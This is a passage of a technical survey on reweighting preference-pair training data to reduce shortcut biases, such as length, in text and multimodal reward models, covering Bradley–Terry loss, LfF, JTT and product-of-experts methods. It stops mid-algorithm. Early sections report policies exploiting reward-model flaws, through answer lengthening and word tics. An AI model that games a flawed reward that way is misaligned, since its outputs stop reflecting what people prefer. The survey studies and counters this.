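# Adaptive sample reweighting against dataset bias in reward models

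## Reward models and the biases they learn from preference data

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt. The score is meant to predict how much people would prefer that answer. Developers of language models use reward models in place of human judges, who cannot rate every answer that training produces. A reward model learns from records of past choices between answers, and those records contain patterns that have little to do with quality, such as the longer of two answers usually winning. A reward model that learns such a pattern passes it on to any language model trained with its scores. Adaptive sample reweighting methods try to reduce this bias by using a signal computed during training to change how much each record counts, while leaving the records unchanged.

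### Training on preference pairs

The best-known use of a reward model is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A language model, here called the policy, writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Another use, best-of-N sampling, takes less compute. It draws N answers from the policy and keeps the one with the highest score. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) also lists data filtering as a use.

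The training data consist of preference pairs: a prompt with two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The mark may come from a paid annotator, from votes on a website or from another model. The standard way to learn from such pairs is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking things from paired comparisons. It takes the score of the chosen answer minus the score of the rejected one, the margin m, and turns it into a probability that the chosen answer wins, σ(m) = 1/(1 + e^(−m)). The Bradley–Terry loss for the pair is

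loss = −log σ(m)

and training lowers its average over all pairs. Only differences between scores enter the loss, so adding the same constant to every score changes nothing.

The gradient of the loss, which sets the size and direction of each training step, is

∇loss = −(1 − σ(m)) ∇m

The factor 1 − σ(m) is the probability that the model gives to the wrong order. It is about 0.05 at a margin of 3, 0.5 at zero, and about 0.95 at −3. Other things being equal, a pair with a margin of −3 therefore affects the training update about twenty times as much as a pair with a margin of 3. Ordinary training already emphasises badly predicted pairs, even without added weights.

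The size of ∇m also varies from pair to pair. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, showed that it depends on how far apart the two answers lie in the model's internal representation. They sorted pairs into groups with nearly the same prediction error, and within each group the gradient still grew with that distance. Two programs that differ by one faulty line lie close together, so even when the model ranks them wrongly, they produce a weaker update than a refusal and a harmful answer, which lie far apart.

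### What a policy does with the errors

Optimising a policy against an imperfect score can make the answers worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes the classic 2023 demonstration, in which Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators. The gold score first rose as the policy moved away from its starting point, and then fell. An imperfect score does not always cause this decline. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a reward model that is wrong by the same constant everywhere. It still ranks all answers correctly, so choosing by its score does no harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour something that optimisation can readily produce more of.

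Length is a good example of such a bias. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, on three datasets. On WebGPT, a set of long-form questions with human labels, the average answer grew from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained. The share was 27% on RLCD, a set of dialogues with automatically generated labels, and 53% on Stack, a set of technical questions with labels from StackExchange votes.

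Another experiment dropped the reward model and rewarded the policy only for approaching a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting policy's answers beat the starting model's 56% of the time, compared with 58% when the policy was trained with the learned reward model. The judges were language models, which may be biased toward longer answers, so the result may reflect the evaluation as much as the training.

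A reward signal can favour particular words as well as length. *Where the goblins came from* (OpenAI, 2026) traces a growing tendency of OpenAI's models to mention goblins and gremlins to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, that reward tended to score answers containing these words above answers to the same problem without them. The tendency then spread to conversations in which nobody had selected the personality.

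### Dataset bias and shortcuts

Dataset bias here means that the training pairs contain a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in those pairs but does not make an answer better. For a given shortcut, a pair is bias-aligned if the shortcut points to the chosen answer and bias-conflicting if it points to the rejected one. These terms come from work on image classifiers such as *Learning from Failure* (2020). If the shortcut is length, a pair is bias-aligned when people chose the longer answer and bias-conflicting when they chose the shorter one.

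The imbalance between the groups can be mild. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) reports that the longer answer is chosen in 56–63% of pairs across open preference datasets. This range comes from Singhal and colleagues, who measured 55.7% on WebGPT, 59.6% on Stack and 63.1% on RLCD. It covers only three datasets, all several years old, and RLCD, which has the highest share, uses synthetic labels.

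Reward models trained on these datasets rely on length much more than those percentages suggest. Singhal and colleagues measured the correlation between length and score within sets of eight answers to the same prompt, and found averages of 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 for the datasets in the same order. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model amplifying the imbalance in its data.

That reading is plausible, but the two sets of numbers do not prove it. If length had a small real effect on people's choices and everything else were noise, the best possible reward model would score by length alone. Its scores would have a correlation of 1 with length, even though people chose the longer answer only 56% of the time. The correlations do show that length dominates what these models learned.

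Singhal and colleagues also tracked each pair's margin over several epochs of training. Most margins stayed near zero, meaning that the model learned little from most pairs. The longer answer had lost in the overwhelming majority of pairs with large negative margins, where the model was confidently wrong. Confident errors therefore identified bias-conflicting pairs without any need to measure length.

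### Which biases persist

Showing people and models the same pairs gives better evidence of amplification. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* for length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. A language model rewrote answers to exaggerate one feature at a time while keeping the rest as constant as possible, and three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. The presence of the exaggerated feature had a correlation of −0.12 on average with human choices and +0.36 with the choices of a strong reward model. Noise in human labels can weaken a correlation, but it would not normally reverse its sign.

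The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of the pairs, and on more than half of those for jargon and vagueness. Lists make an instructive exception. The models favoured the list version 89.5% of the time, which looks alarming, yet disagreement with people was at its lowest there, around 15%, because people liked the lists too. In a sample of the training data, annotators had also picked the structured answer in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had structure. A strong preference for a cue is therefore not enough to establish a bias. One has to know what people prefer when the cue alone changes. (The same study proposes extra training pairs as a remedy.)

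In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models. Four were at or near the top of current rankings, and the fifth, built on the DeBERTa language model, was considerably older. To test for length bias, they used grade-school maths problems, where padding an answer doesn't change whether it is correct. They checked whether each model scored a correct answer above a wrong one, first when the correct answer was about 171 words long and then when it was padded to about 477. The wrong answers averaged 184 words.

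| Reward model | Accuracy, concise correct answer (%) | Accuracy, padded correct answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 49.5 | 83.7 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3 | 67.5 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9 | 71.0 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2 | 56.2 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2 | 67.7 |

The old model shows the classic bias toward longer answers. It cannot tell right from wrong when answers are equally long, and it picks the padded answer most of the time. The newer four also use length as a shortcut, but they favor shorter answers. Their developers had curated the training data against verbosity, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this went too far.

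The other biases in the audit also persist. Putting "I'm not entirely sure" in front of a correct answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. When the user's message suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement with it highest in 24% to 63% of cases, even though Fein and colleagues tested each model only on questions it got right without the suggestion. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that their reward models preferred sycophantic answers no more than people did, but they tested an agreeable tone rather than deference to a false claim. The audit also found that scores depended on the position of the correct option in a list, and weakly on how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models. A correction applied to the finished model reduced the length, uncertainty and position biases, but not the sycophancy or style biases.

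### RM-Bench and RewardBench 2

Accuracy on held-out pairs can hide these biases, since those pairs usually contain the same shortcuts. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) built *RM-Bench* to test content separately from style. They gave each prompt, drawn from chat, code, maths or safety, a correct and an incorrect answer. In most cases GPT-4o wrote both, so that differences in the writers' general skill would not reveal which answer was correct. They then had each answer rewritten in three increasingly rich styles: short, detailed plain text, and detailed text with Markdown formatting.

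Pairing every version of the correct answer with every version of the incorrect one yields nine comparisons per prompt. The Normal score is the average accuracy on the three comparisons where the styles match. The Easy score is the average on the three where the correct answer has the richer style, and the Hard score is the average on the three where the incorrect answer does. Easy comparisons are bias-aligned with respect to length and formatting, and Hard ones are bias-conflicting. Random guessing gives 50% on all three scores.

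In one example about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct one-sentence explanation and 4.47 to the same sentence with "superposition" replaced by "entanglement", which makes it false. A longer version of the false sentence got 4.66.

In 2024, the model with the highest average score was below chance on Hard. A model that Wang and colleagues trained in 2026 on an uncurated weighting of Skywork-Reward-Preference v0.2, a widely used dataset, still scored below chance. Scores have risen sharply with better data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), for example, describes models trained on 26 million preference pairs that people and language models filtered together.

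| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (Liu and colleagues) | 89.0 | 74.7 | 46.6 |
| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (Wang and colleagues) | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 91.9 | 85.7 | 70.1 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 97.0 | 95.0 | 86.5 |

A Hard score means little without the Easy score, because a model that always favoured the shorter, plainer answer would get 100% on Hard and 0% on Easy. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct showed a milder form of this bias in the 2024 ranking, with 57.5% on Easy and 69.4% on Hard. The direction of a bias can also vary with the material. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B does better on Easy than on Hard, so richer style still helps an answer there, but the same model, also referred to as Skywork-Llama-8B, gave lower scores to padded maths answers in the audit.

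RewardBench 2 is a broader test of 1,865 prompts that follows RewardBench, an older benchmark that compares two answers at a time. It covers factuality, precise instruction following, maths, safety, focus (staying on the topic of the prompt) and ties. Outside the ties domain, the reward model must score the one correct answer highest among four, so random guessing scores 25%. The ties domain has questions with several equally good answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow, and tests whether the gap in scores between right and wrong answers exceeds the spread among the right ones. The final score is the unweighted average of the six domains.

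A high score on either benchmark does not guarantee a better policy. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench results and later policy performance, but it was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Malik and colleagues found that RLHF results can drop considerably when the reward model and the policy come from different model families, regardless of the benchmark score.

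### What a sample weight does

A sample weight is a number w by which training multiplies a pair's loss. The gradient for the pair becomes

−w (1 − σ(m)) ∇m

so the weight acts on top of the emphasis that the Bradley–Terry loss already supplies. A weight of 2 has the same effect on the total loss as a second copy of the pair, and a weight of 0 deletes it. When the weight depends on the model's own outputs, the training code usually treats it as a constant in computing the gradient. Otherwise the model could lower its loss by shrinking the weights instead of ranking better. Xie and colleagues use such a weight to cancel the distance effect described above: they divide each pair's loss by the distance between its two answers and rescale so that the weights stay near 1 on average. Accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning category rose by more than 5%.

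The built-in factor 1 − σ(m) gives badly predicted pairs more weight, but it does not remove a shortcut by itself. If a reward model can see only which answer is longer, it gives every bias-aligned pair a margin of s and every bias-conflicting pair a margin of −s. When the longer answer is the chosen one in 60 of 100 pairs, training settles where σ(s) = 0.6, at s ≈ 0.41. Each of the 40 conflicting pairs then has a weight of 0.6, and each of the 60 aligned pairs has a weight of 0.4. Their opposing contributions to the gradient both total 24 and cancel, so the bias stops growing but remains.

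If every conflicting pair is given a weight w, the balance moves to σ(s) = 60/(60 + 40w). At w = 1.5 the two groups have equal total weight, so s is zero and length no longer affects the reward. At w = 3, s ≈ −0.69, and the model favours short answers more strongly than it favoured long ones before reweighting. The right weight is harder to find for a real reward model, which also uses the content of the answers, but the risk of overshooting is the same.

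Singhal and colleagues tested a crude form of reweighting by discarding pairs, equivalent to giving them zero weight, until longer and shorter answers won equally often at every size of length difference. On WebGPT, the correlation between length and score went from 0.72 to −0.13, but accuracy fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above chance. On RLCD, accuracy fell from 80% to 73.1%, while the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. This kind of balancing also requires someone to identify the cue in advance. An adaptive method instead adjusts each pair's weight during training, based on a model's errors or on how much its score depends on the cue.

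## Using a biased model's failures to weight training data

An adaptive method has to find the pairs on which a shortcut fails, usually without any labels for the shortcut. One solution is to train a second model, the shortcut model, to rely on the shortcut as heavily as possible. Its errors indicate which examples are bias-conflicting, and the main model trains with more weight on those. Junhyun Nam and colleagues introduced the best-known version, *Learning from Failure* (LfF), for image classification in 2020, and researchers have since applied its weighting formula to reward models.

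### Why early errors reveal a shortcut

Nam and colleagues trained a network to name the handwritten digits in Colored MNIST, where each digit had its own colour in 99% of the training images. On test images where colour and digit were unrelated, the network got 50.3% right, compared with 96.4% for one trained on unbiased data. When they trained a network to name the colour instead, the digit was just as strongly correlated with the answer, but accuracy was 99.97%. They concluded that a bias does harm only when the misleading cue is easier to learn than the target.

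The evidence for "easier" is partly circular, because they mostly infer how easy a cue is from the harm it does. They also varied the cue directly, with mixed results. Changing the amount of colour noise made almost no difference to ordinary training. On a set of photographs with artificial corruptions such as fog or pixelation, accuracy fell from 35.4% to 22.7% as the corruption became more severe. This result fits the claim, because severe corruption is easier to recognise and also hides the object.

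The order of learning is better established. When the bias was harmful, the loss on bias-aligned images dropped quickly to nearly zero. The loss on bias-conflicting images rose at first and fell only after the network had almost fully learned the aligned images. When the bias was harmless, the two loss curves were nearly indistinguishable. A network's errors early in training therefore show where a harmful shortcut fails. The confident errors that Singhal and colleagues found in reward models fit this pattern.

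In these image sets, the cue almost determines the label, which is how Nam and colleagues define a biased dataset. Length is a much weaker cue in the preference datasets described above.

### Two networks trained side by side

LfF trains the shortcut model and the main model together. For each batch, it updates the shortcut model with a loss that strengthens its bias, computes a weight for each example from the two models' losses, and updates the main model with the weighted loss.

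The loss for the shortcut model is generalised cross-entropy (GCE). If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label,

GCE = (1 − p^q) / q

where q is a constant between 0 and 1. As q approaches 0, this becomes the ordinary cross-entropy loss, −log p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p. The gradient is p^q times the ordinary gradient, so GCE plays down the examples that the model currently gets wrong. At q = 0.7, an example with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its ordinary gradient, while one with p = 0.1 keeps only 20%.

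*Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduced the GCE loss to keep networks from fitting wrong labels. LfF uses it for nearly the opposite purpose, to train a model that is meant to learn only the shortcut. Bias-conflicting examples act as the noise for this model, and GCE helps it ignore them. Nam and colleagues took q = 0.7 from the earlier paper without tuning it.

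The weight for the main model is the relative difficulty:

W = L_S / (L_S + L_M)

Here L_S is the shortcut model's ordinary cross-entropy loss on the example, and L_M is the main model's. The weight approaches 1 when the shortcut model fails and the main model succeeds. It is 0.5 whenever the two losses are equal, however large they are. A pair that is hard for both models, perhaps because its label is wrong, gets no more weight than a pair that is easy for both. To keep the weights stable, LfF computes them from moving averages of the losses.

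With 99.5% of the Colored MNIST training images bias-aligned, LfF raised accuracy on unbiased test images from 35.3% to 63.4%. With 95% aligned, the gain was smaller, from 77.6% to 85.4%. LfF did slightly better than group DRO, which minimises the loss on the worst group and requires a colour label for every training image. These figures are dated, and they come from a network with three hidden layers of 100 units each, trained on data with an artificial bias. On real photographs of celebrities, where gender was a misleading cue for hair colour, accuracy rose from 70.3% to 84.2%.

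The method depends heavily on training the shortcut model with generalized cross-entropy (GCE). When the shortcut matched the label in 99% of training examples, Nam and colleagues' main model scored 74.0% with GCE and 49.9% with ordinary cross-entropy, about the same as with no correction.

### A worked example with answer length

The formula applies unchanged to preference pairs, because the Bradley–Terry loss is the cross-entropy loss for predicting which answer was chosen. If the longer answer is chosen in 80 of 100 pairs and the shortcut model's only input is length, ordinary training leads the model to give the longer answer a probability of 0.8. Its loss is then −log 0.8 ≈ 0.22 on each of the 80 aligned pairs and −log 0.2 ≈ 1.61 on each of the 20 conflicting ones.

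At the start of training, the main model knows nothing and has a loss of 0.69 on every pair. The weights are

- aligned pairs: 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.69) ≈ 0.24
- conflicting pairs: 1.61 / (1.61 + 0.69) ≈ 0.70

The conflicting pairs now account for 20 × 0.70 = 14 units of weight out of a total of about 33.5. Their share has risen from 20% to about 42%, still short of the 50% at which length would no longer help predict the preferred response.

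Now suppose the main model has learned the task well, with a loss of 0.1 on every pair. The weights become 0.69 and 0.94, and the conflicting share falls back to about 25%. As the main model's loss shrinks, all the weights approach 1 and the method becomes ordinary training. This may be harmless if the main model has learned to judge quality, since it then needs little correction.

A more serious weakness is that the formula corrects nothing when the main model makes the same predictions as the length-only model. Both losses are then equal on every pair, so every weight is 0.5. If the main model could use only length, further training would not change it, because ordinary training on these pairs produces the length-only model. This lack of correction when both models are equally biased helps to explain why LfF failed without GCE.

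On the same 100 pairs, a length-only model minimizes GCE when its odds for the longer answer are (80/20)^(1/(1−q)). With q = 0.7, that is about 102 to 1, or a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.8. Its cross-entropy loss is then 0.01 on the aligned pairs and 4.63 on the conflicting ones. If the main model's loss is 0.69 on every pair, the conflicting pairs' share of the total weight rises to 94%.

On Colored MNIST, such a large share does little harm because the digit gives the right label in both groups. Human preferences are noisier, and a reward model only partly learns quality, so there is a greater risk of overcorrecting towards short answers.

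### How biased the shortcut model should be

In *Revisiting the Importance of Amplifying Bias for Debiasing*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2022) argued that LfF's shortcut model was not biased enough. Even when only 1% of the training images were bias-conflicting, the shortcut model learned something from them, which narrowed the gap between their weights and those of the other images. To prevent this, they removed bias-conflicting images from the shortcut model's training data. They briefly trained five preliminary models with GCE from different random starts, and discarded an image if at least three of the five gave its correct label a probability below 0.99. The main model still trained on all the images.

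They used five models because a single model captured only part of the bias. In a dataset of face photographs where the task was to judge age and gender was the misleading cue, one model focused mainly on the lips and another on the hair. The table gives accuracy on unbiased test images for that dataset.

| Bias-conflicting images in training (%) | Ordinary training | LfF | LfF with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
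| 0.5 | 55.6 | 65.2 | 67.4 |
| 1 | 61.0 | 69.2 | 75.1 |
| 2 | 69.0 | 73.1 | 80.3 |
| 5 | 82.9 | 79.8 | 85.5 |

Filtering helped at every level, but the trend in the LfF column is more relevant to reward models. LfF's advantage over ordinary training shrinks as conflicting images become more common, and at 5% LfF does worse. In preference data, about 40% of pairs conflict with the length shortcut. Results from face photographs with 5% conflicting images are weak evidence about answer pairs with 40%, but they give no reason to expect large gains under mild bias. Lee and colleagues also reported each method's best test-set accuracy during training, which inflates the results for all of them.

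Strengthening the biased model's bias helps only if the main model tends to learn the same one. *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (2026) notes that this whole family of methods works to the extent that the inferred bias matches the main model's, and that the signal may instead reflect ordinary difficulty or noise. For example, a reward model with a length bias gains little from a shortcut model that relies on formatting.

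### A fixed set of early errors

*Just Train Twice* (JTT; Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) replaces the two interacting networks with a simpler procedure. It trains an ordinary model for a limited number of epochs, lists the training examples that the model misclassifies, and trains a new model on data in which each listed example appears several times. The weights take only two values and never change. In the example with 100 pairs, a length-only model misranks exactly the 20 conflicting pairs, so including each of them four times would balance the groups. The user must choose the number of repeats, and the right number depends on how biased the data are.

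They compared JTT with LfF and with CVaR DRO, which weights examples by raw loss. CVaR DRO repeatedly selects the fraction of examples on which the main model itself currently has the highest loss, and trains on those. They measured worst-group accuracy by dividing the test set by label and cue, for example into waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land, and reporting the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

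| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA (gender) | MultiNLI (negation words) | CivilComments (demographic terms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 72.6 | 47.2 | 67.9 | 57.4 |
| CVaR DRO | 75.9 | 64.4 | 68.0 | 60.5 |
| LfF | 78.0 | 77.2 | 70.2 | 58.8 |
| JTT | 86.7 | 81.1 | 72.6 | 69.3 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 91.4 | 88.9 | 77.7 | 69.9 |

The misleading cue is in brackets. The first two datasets contain images. The task in MultiNLI (MNLI) is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, and the task in CivilComments is to decide whether an online comment is toxic. LfF and JTT are still standard baselines in newer work such as *Sebra* (2025).

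JTT's list of errors only roughly identifies the worst group. On Waterbirds, the list included 87.5% of the worst group, waterbirds on land, but they made up only 19.1% of the list. On MultiNLI, the worst group made up 2.2% of the list, barely twice its share of the training data. The Waterbirds list also contained many waterbirds on water, where the background suggests the correct label, probably because waterbirds of any kind were rare. Removing these images from the list lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues instead swapped every listed image for a random one from the same group, accuracy barely changed. Accuracy therefore depended on how much weight each group received, and very little on which of its images were listed.

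Raw loss did worse because the set of highest-loss examples kept changing. On Waterbirds, the worst group's share of that set varied between 1% and 10% during training. Updating JTT's list from the main model's current errors had a similar effect. Worst-group accuracy was 77.1% with updates every 10 epochs and 72.1% with updates every 20, though updates every 50 epochs did no harm (88.6%). This is probably because the main model's errors become less informative about the shortcut as the model stops using it. LfF also updates its weights constantly, but it keeps a separate shortcut model whose errors should remain informative.

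Stopping the first model at the right time also matters. On Waterbirds, JTT worked well when the first stage lasted 40 to 60 epochs and worse outside that range. A model that trains too long may fit every example and leave no errors to list, a risk that *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels* (2022) also notes.

All these methods needed some labels for the cue, because the settings behind the results in the table were chosen by worst-group accuracy on labelled validation data. When Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues chose the settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 78.0% to 44.1% for LfF and from 86.7% to 62.5% for JTT. The labelled set can be small, as JTT still reached 86.9% with 119 validation images, but someone had to know which cue to label.

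### Combining predictions with a bias-only model

An older approach combines the shortcut model's prediction with the main model's during training and removes it afterwards. In *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019) built shortcut models whose only input was a known bias, such as how many words two sentences share. They then trained the main model in a product of experts, which multiplies the two models' probabilities and rescales them to sum to 1. Because the shortcut model already accounts for the bias, learning it would do little to reduce the main model's training loss.

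For a preference pair, multiplying probabilities means adding margins. If m is the main model's margin and s is the frozen shortcut model's, the loss is −log σ(m + s) and its gradient is

−(1 − σ(m + s)) ∇m

This is the ordinary gradient with a sample weight of (1 − σ(m + s)) / (1 − σ(m)). With only two answers to choose from, a product of experts is therefore a form of reweighting. *UNMASK* (2026) similarly describes the method as down-weighting examples that the bias-only model predicts confidently.

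Clark and colleagues also tried weighting each example by 1 minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label. The next table shows the percentage of total weight that each rule gives to the 20 conflicting pairs in the 80/20 example.

| Weighting rule | Main model's loss is 0.69 everywhere | Main model's loss is 0.1 everywhere | Main model copies the length-only model |
|---|---|---|---|
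| Main model's raw loss | 20 | 20 | 64 |
| Relative difficulty | 42 | 25 | 20 |
| Relative difficulty, shortcut model trained with GCE | 94 | 73 | 82 |
| 1 − shortcut model's probability | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Product of experts | 50 | 74 | 50 |

The plain weight balances the groups exactly because the length-only model's probabilities match the true frequencies. As the main model improves, relative difficulty weighting becomes more like ordinary training, while the product of experts puts more weight on the conflicting pairs.

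In tests by Clark and colleagues, neither the plain weight nor the product of experts was consistently better. On HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to defeat word-overlap shortcuts, the plain weight raised the accuracy of the language model BERT from 62.4% to 69.2%, and the product of experts raised it to 67.9%. On reading-comprehension questions with distracting sentences added, the product of experts raised the score from 42.5 to 47.2, while the plain weight slightly lowered it. One of their synthetic tests suggests why. When a cue ruled out one of three labels, the bias-only model gave the correct label a probability of about 50% almost every time, so the plain weights were nearly uniform. The product of experts could still use the fact that one label was excluded, but this advantage disappears for preference pairs, which have only two possible labels.

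The product of experts also assumes that the cue and the rest of the input are independent once the label is known. Clark and colleagues deliberately broke this assumption by adding a second feature that showed when the cue was unreliable. The main model learned to cancel the bias-only model's prediction in those cases. It gave the label suggested by the cue an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would have given 33%. They brought the average to 34.5% by letting the main model learn how much weight to give the bias-only model's prediction on each example. Length is likely to break the assumption too, since longer answers tend to contain more facts, more steps and more chances for error.

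*RUBi* (Cadene, Dancette and colleagues, 2019) combines predictions in another way, for questions about images. A branch that receives only the question produces a number between 0 and 1 for each possible answer, and these numbers multiply the main model's scores. In the paper's example, which asks for the colour of a banana, the branch lowers the loss from 0.22 to 0.06 if the banana is yellow and raises it from 0.69 to 1.20 if it is green. On a test set where the usual answers differ from those in training, accuracy rose from 38.5% to 47.1%. Nam and colleagues then replaced relative difficulty in LfF with this rule, and accuracy reached only 36.4% on Colored MNIST with 99.5% of training examples aligned with the bias. They took this as evidence that reweighting generally works better than altering predictions, but one artificial dataset is not enough to establish that, and the reading-comprehension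 results suggest the opposite.

All of these bias-only models required someone to name the bias. *Learning from others' mistakes* (Sanh, Wolf and colleagues, 2020) removed that requirement by using a small language model as the shortcut model. The small model had 4 million parameters, the main model had 110 million, and both trained on the same MNLI sentence pairs. Of 1,000 confident errors by the small model, 43% came from treating a negation word as a sign of contradiction, and another 43% came from treating heavy word overlap as a sign of agreement. Researchers had already identified both shortcuts by hand.

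Training the main model in a product of experts with this shortcut model raised its accuracy from 26.7% to 56.4% on the HANS pairs where word overlap misleads. Its accuracy fell from 98.1% to 81.1% on the pairs where overlap gives the right answer, and from 84.5% to 81.4% on ordinary MNLI pairs. Adding some of the ordinary loss reversed most of these drops, but also about half of the gain on the misleading pairs.

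Sanh and colleagues then tried larger shortcut models, which learn more of the real task along with the shortcuts. When the shortcut model had 41 million parameters, the main model learned to use the shortcut in reverse, getting 97% of the misleading pairs right but only 3% of the pairs where overlap was a reliable cue. Its accuracy on ordinary pairs fell to 28%, below chance for three labels.

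## Reweighting multimodal reward models by text-only failure

Multimodal reward models score an answer given both an image and a question. A simple way to build a shortcut model for them is to train a copy without the images. The copy can learn only from the text, so its errors show where the text is uninformative or misleading. Li, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *The Devil Is in the Details*, used such copies to diagnose multimodal reward models, then used the copies' errors to reweight the training data.

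### Accuracy within and across datasets

Li and colleagues built their reward models from InternVL2-8B, an open model that takes images and text as input. They replaced its output layer with one that produces a single score, froze the image encoder, and trained the rest for one epoch with the Bradley–Terry loss.

They trained a separate model on each of three datasets. All three contain image descriptions and questions about images, but their preference pairs have different origins:

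- VLFeedback has 79,258 training prompts with four answers each. GPT-4V supplied the preferences.
- POVID has 16,336 training prompts. Its rejected answers are standard answers with false claims inserted.
- RLHF-V has 5,265 training prompts, for which people corrected the errors in a model's answers.

The table gives the accuracy of each model on test pairs from all three datasets.

| Training data | VLFeedback test (%) | POVID test (%) | RLHF-V test (%) |
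|---|---|---|---|
| VLFeedback | 87.1 | 89.5 | 69.0 |
| POVID | 60.0 | 100.0 | 47.8 |
| RLHF-V | 67.5 | 75.0 | 87.0 |

Average accuracy was 91.4% when the training and test pairs came from the same dataset and 68.1% when they did not. The POVID model was perfect on its own test set and below chance on RLHF-V. The VLFeedback model, however, did slightly better on POVID than on its own test set.

The VLFeedback model transferred best, but it was also trained on the most data. To check whether size was the reason, Li and colleagues trained on only 3,000 VLFeedback prompts. Average accuracy on the other two datasets fell only from 79.3% to 78.8%. Each prompt has four answers, which can form up to six pairs, so 3,000 prompts may still supply as many as 18,000 pairs, about as many as POVID has. The POVID model averaged only 53.9% on the other datasets, so size does not explain its poor transfer.

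### What the text gives away

Li and colleagues next removed the images from training, testing, or both. The table shows accuracy on test pairs from the training dataset.

| Images in training | Images in testing | VLFeedback (%) | POVID (%) | RLHF-V (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 87.1 | 100.0 | 87.0 |
| No | No | 85.4 | 99.5 | 85.5 |
| No | Yes | 86.2 | 99.8 | 84.0 |
| Yes | No | 82.5 | 98.8 | 84.3 |

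Models that never received an image lost only 1.2 percentage points on average. The last row is more informative about ordinary training because its models were trained with images, and they lost just 2.8 points when the images were removed at test time.

High accuracy without images does not prove that a model uses a shortcut, because the text alone can give good reasons to reject an answer, for example when the answer contradicts itself or ignores the question. *BaseReward* (2025) found that adding text-only preference data improved a reward model's judgement on multimodal tasks, particularly in safety and mathematics. Li and colleagues argue that their models use shortcuts because the text-only models also did poorly on datasets other than the ones they were trained on.

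Length accounts for little of this. When Li and colleagues balanced the test sets by length, the text-only models' accuracy on their own datasets fell only slightly, so most of it must have come from other cues. The datasets do differ in length bias, though. The longer answer was the chosen one in 59.8% of VLFeedback pairs and 67.8% of RLHF-V pairs, but in only 31.5% of POVID pairs. A preference for short answers learned from POVID would therefore be wrong on about two thirds of RLHF-V pairs.

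In POVID, for example, the false claims inserted into rejected answers often describe things the question did not ask about, so a model can learn to mark down irrelevant description without comparing any claim to the image. When Li and colleagues slightly edited both answers in one pair to break this pattern, neither the full model nor the text-only model gave the correct answer the higher score. This one pair only illustrates the mechanism, but the text-only model's 99.5% accuracy is much stronger evidence that the insertions are recognisable almost everywhere in the dataset.

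Li and colleagues suggest that models rely on text because it is easier to learn from than detailed images. This resembles Nam and colleagues' account of harmful shortcuts in image classifiers. To test their explanation, Li and colleagues varied the number of tiles into which the model could divide each image, since more tiles preserve finer detail. More tiles generally improved accuracy on other datasets, except for the VLFeedback model. However, going from 6 tiles to 12 barely reduced the models' dependence on text, so image detail can explain only part of the problem. The frozen image encoder may also have contributed to the reliance on text, because training could not adapt the visual features to the task.

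### Shortcut-Failure Degradation

To measure how much a multimodal reward model depends on text, Li and colleagues defined Shortcut-Failure Degradation (SFD). They trained a text-only model on the same dataset and from the same starting weights as the full model. They then took a test set from another dataset and divided it into the pairs that the text-only model ranked correctly and the pairs that it ranked wrongly. SFD is the difference in the full model's accuracy between the two parts:

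SFD = accuracy where the text-only model is right − accuracy where it is wrong

Across the six combinations of training and test datasets, SFD ranged from 14.2 to 57.5 points and averaged 39.5. Li and colleagues concluded that the full models' scores depend mainly on text-only shortcuts. They compared the measure to worst-group accuracy, with the pairs that the text-only model gets wrong as the worst group.

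The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because two models with the same starting weights and training pairs will share many errors anyway. Wrong test labels also widen the gap. If both models judged every pair correctly but a tenth of the labels were wrong, SFD would be 100 points. A useful control would have been to train a second full model, with images but in a different random order, and split the test set by its errors. This would show how large the gap is when both models see the images. Li and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the average of 39.5 points probably overstates the part due to text shortcuts.

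### The two-branch algorithm

The training method runs two reward models side by side, both starting from the same weights. The main branch receives the image, the question and the answers. The text branch receives everything except the image. For each pair, the algorithm

1. computes the main branch's Bradley–Terry loss, L, and the text branch's loss, L_t;
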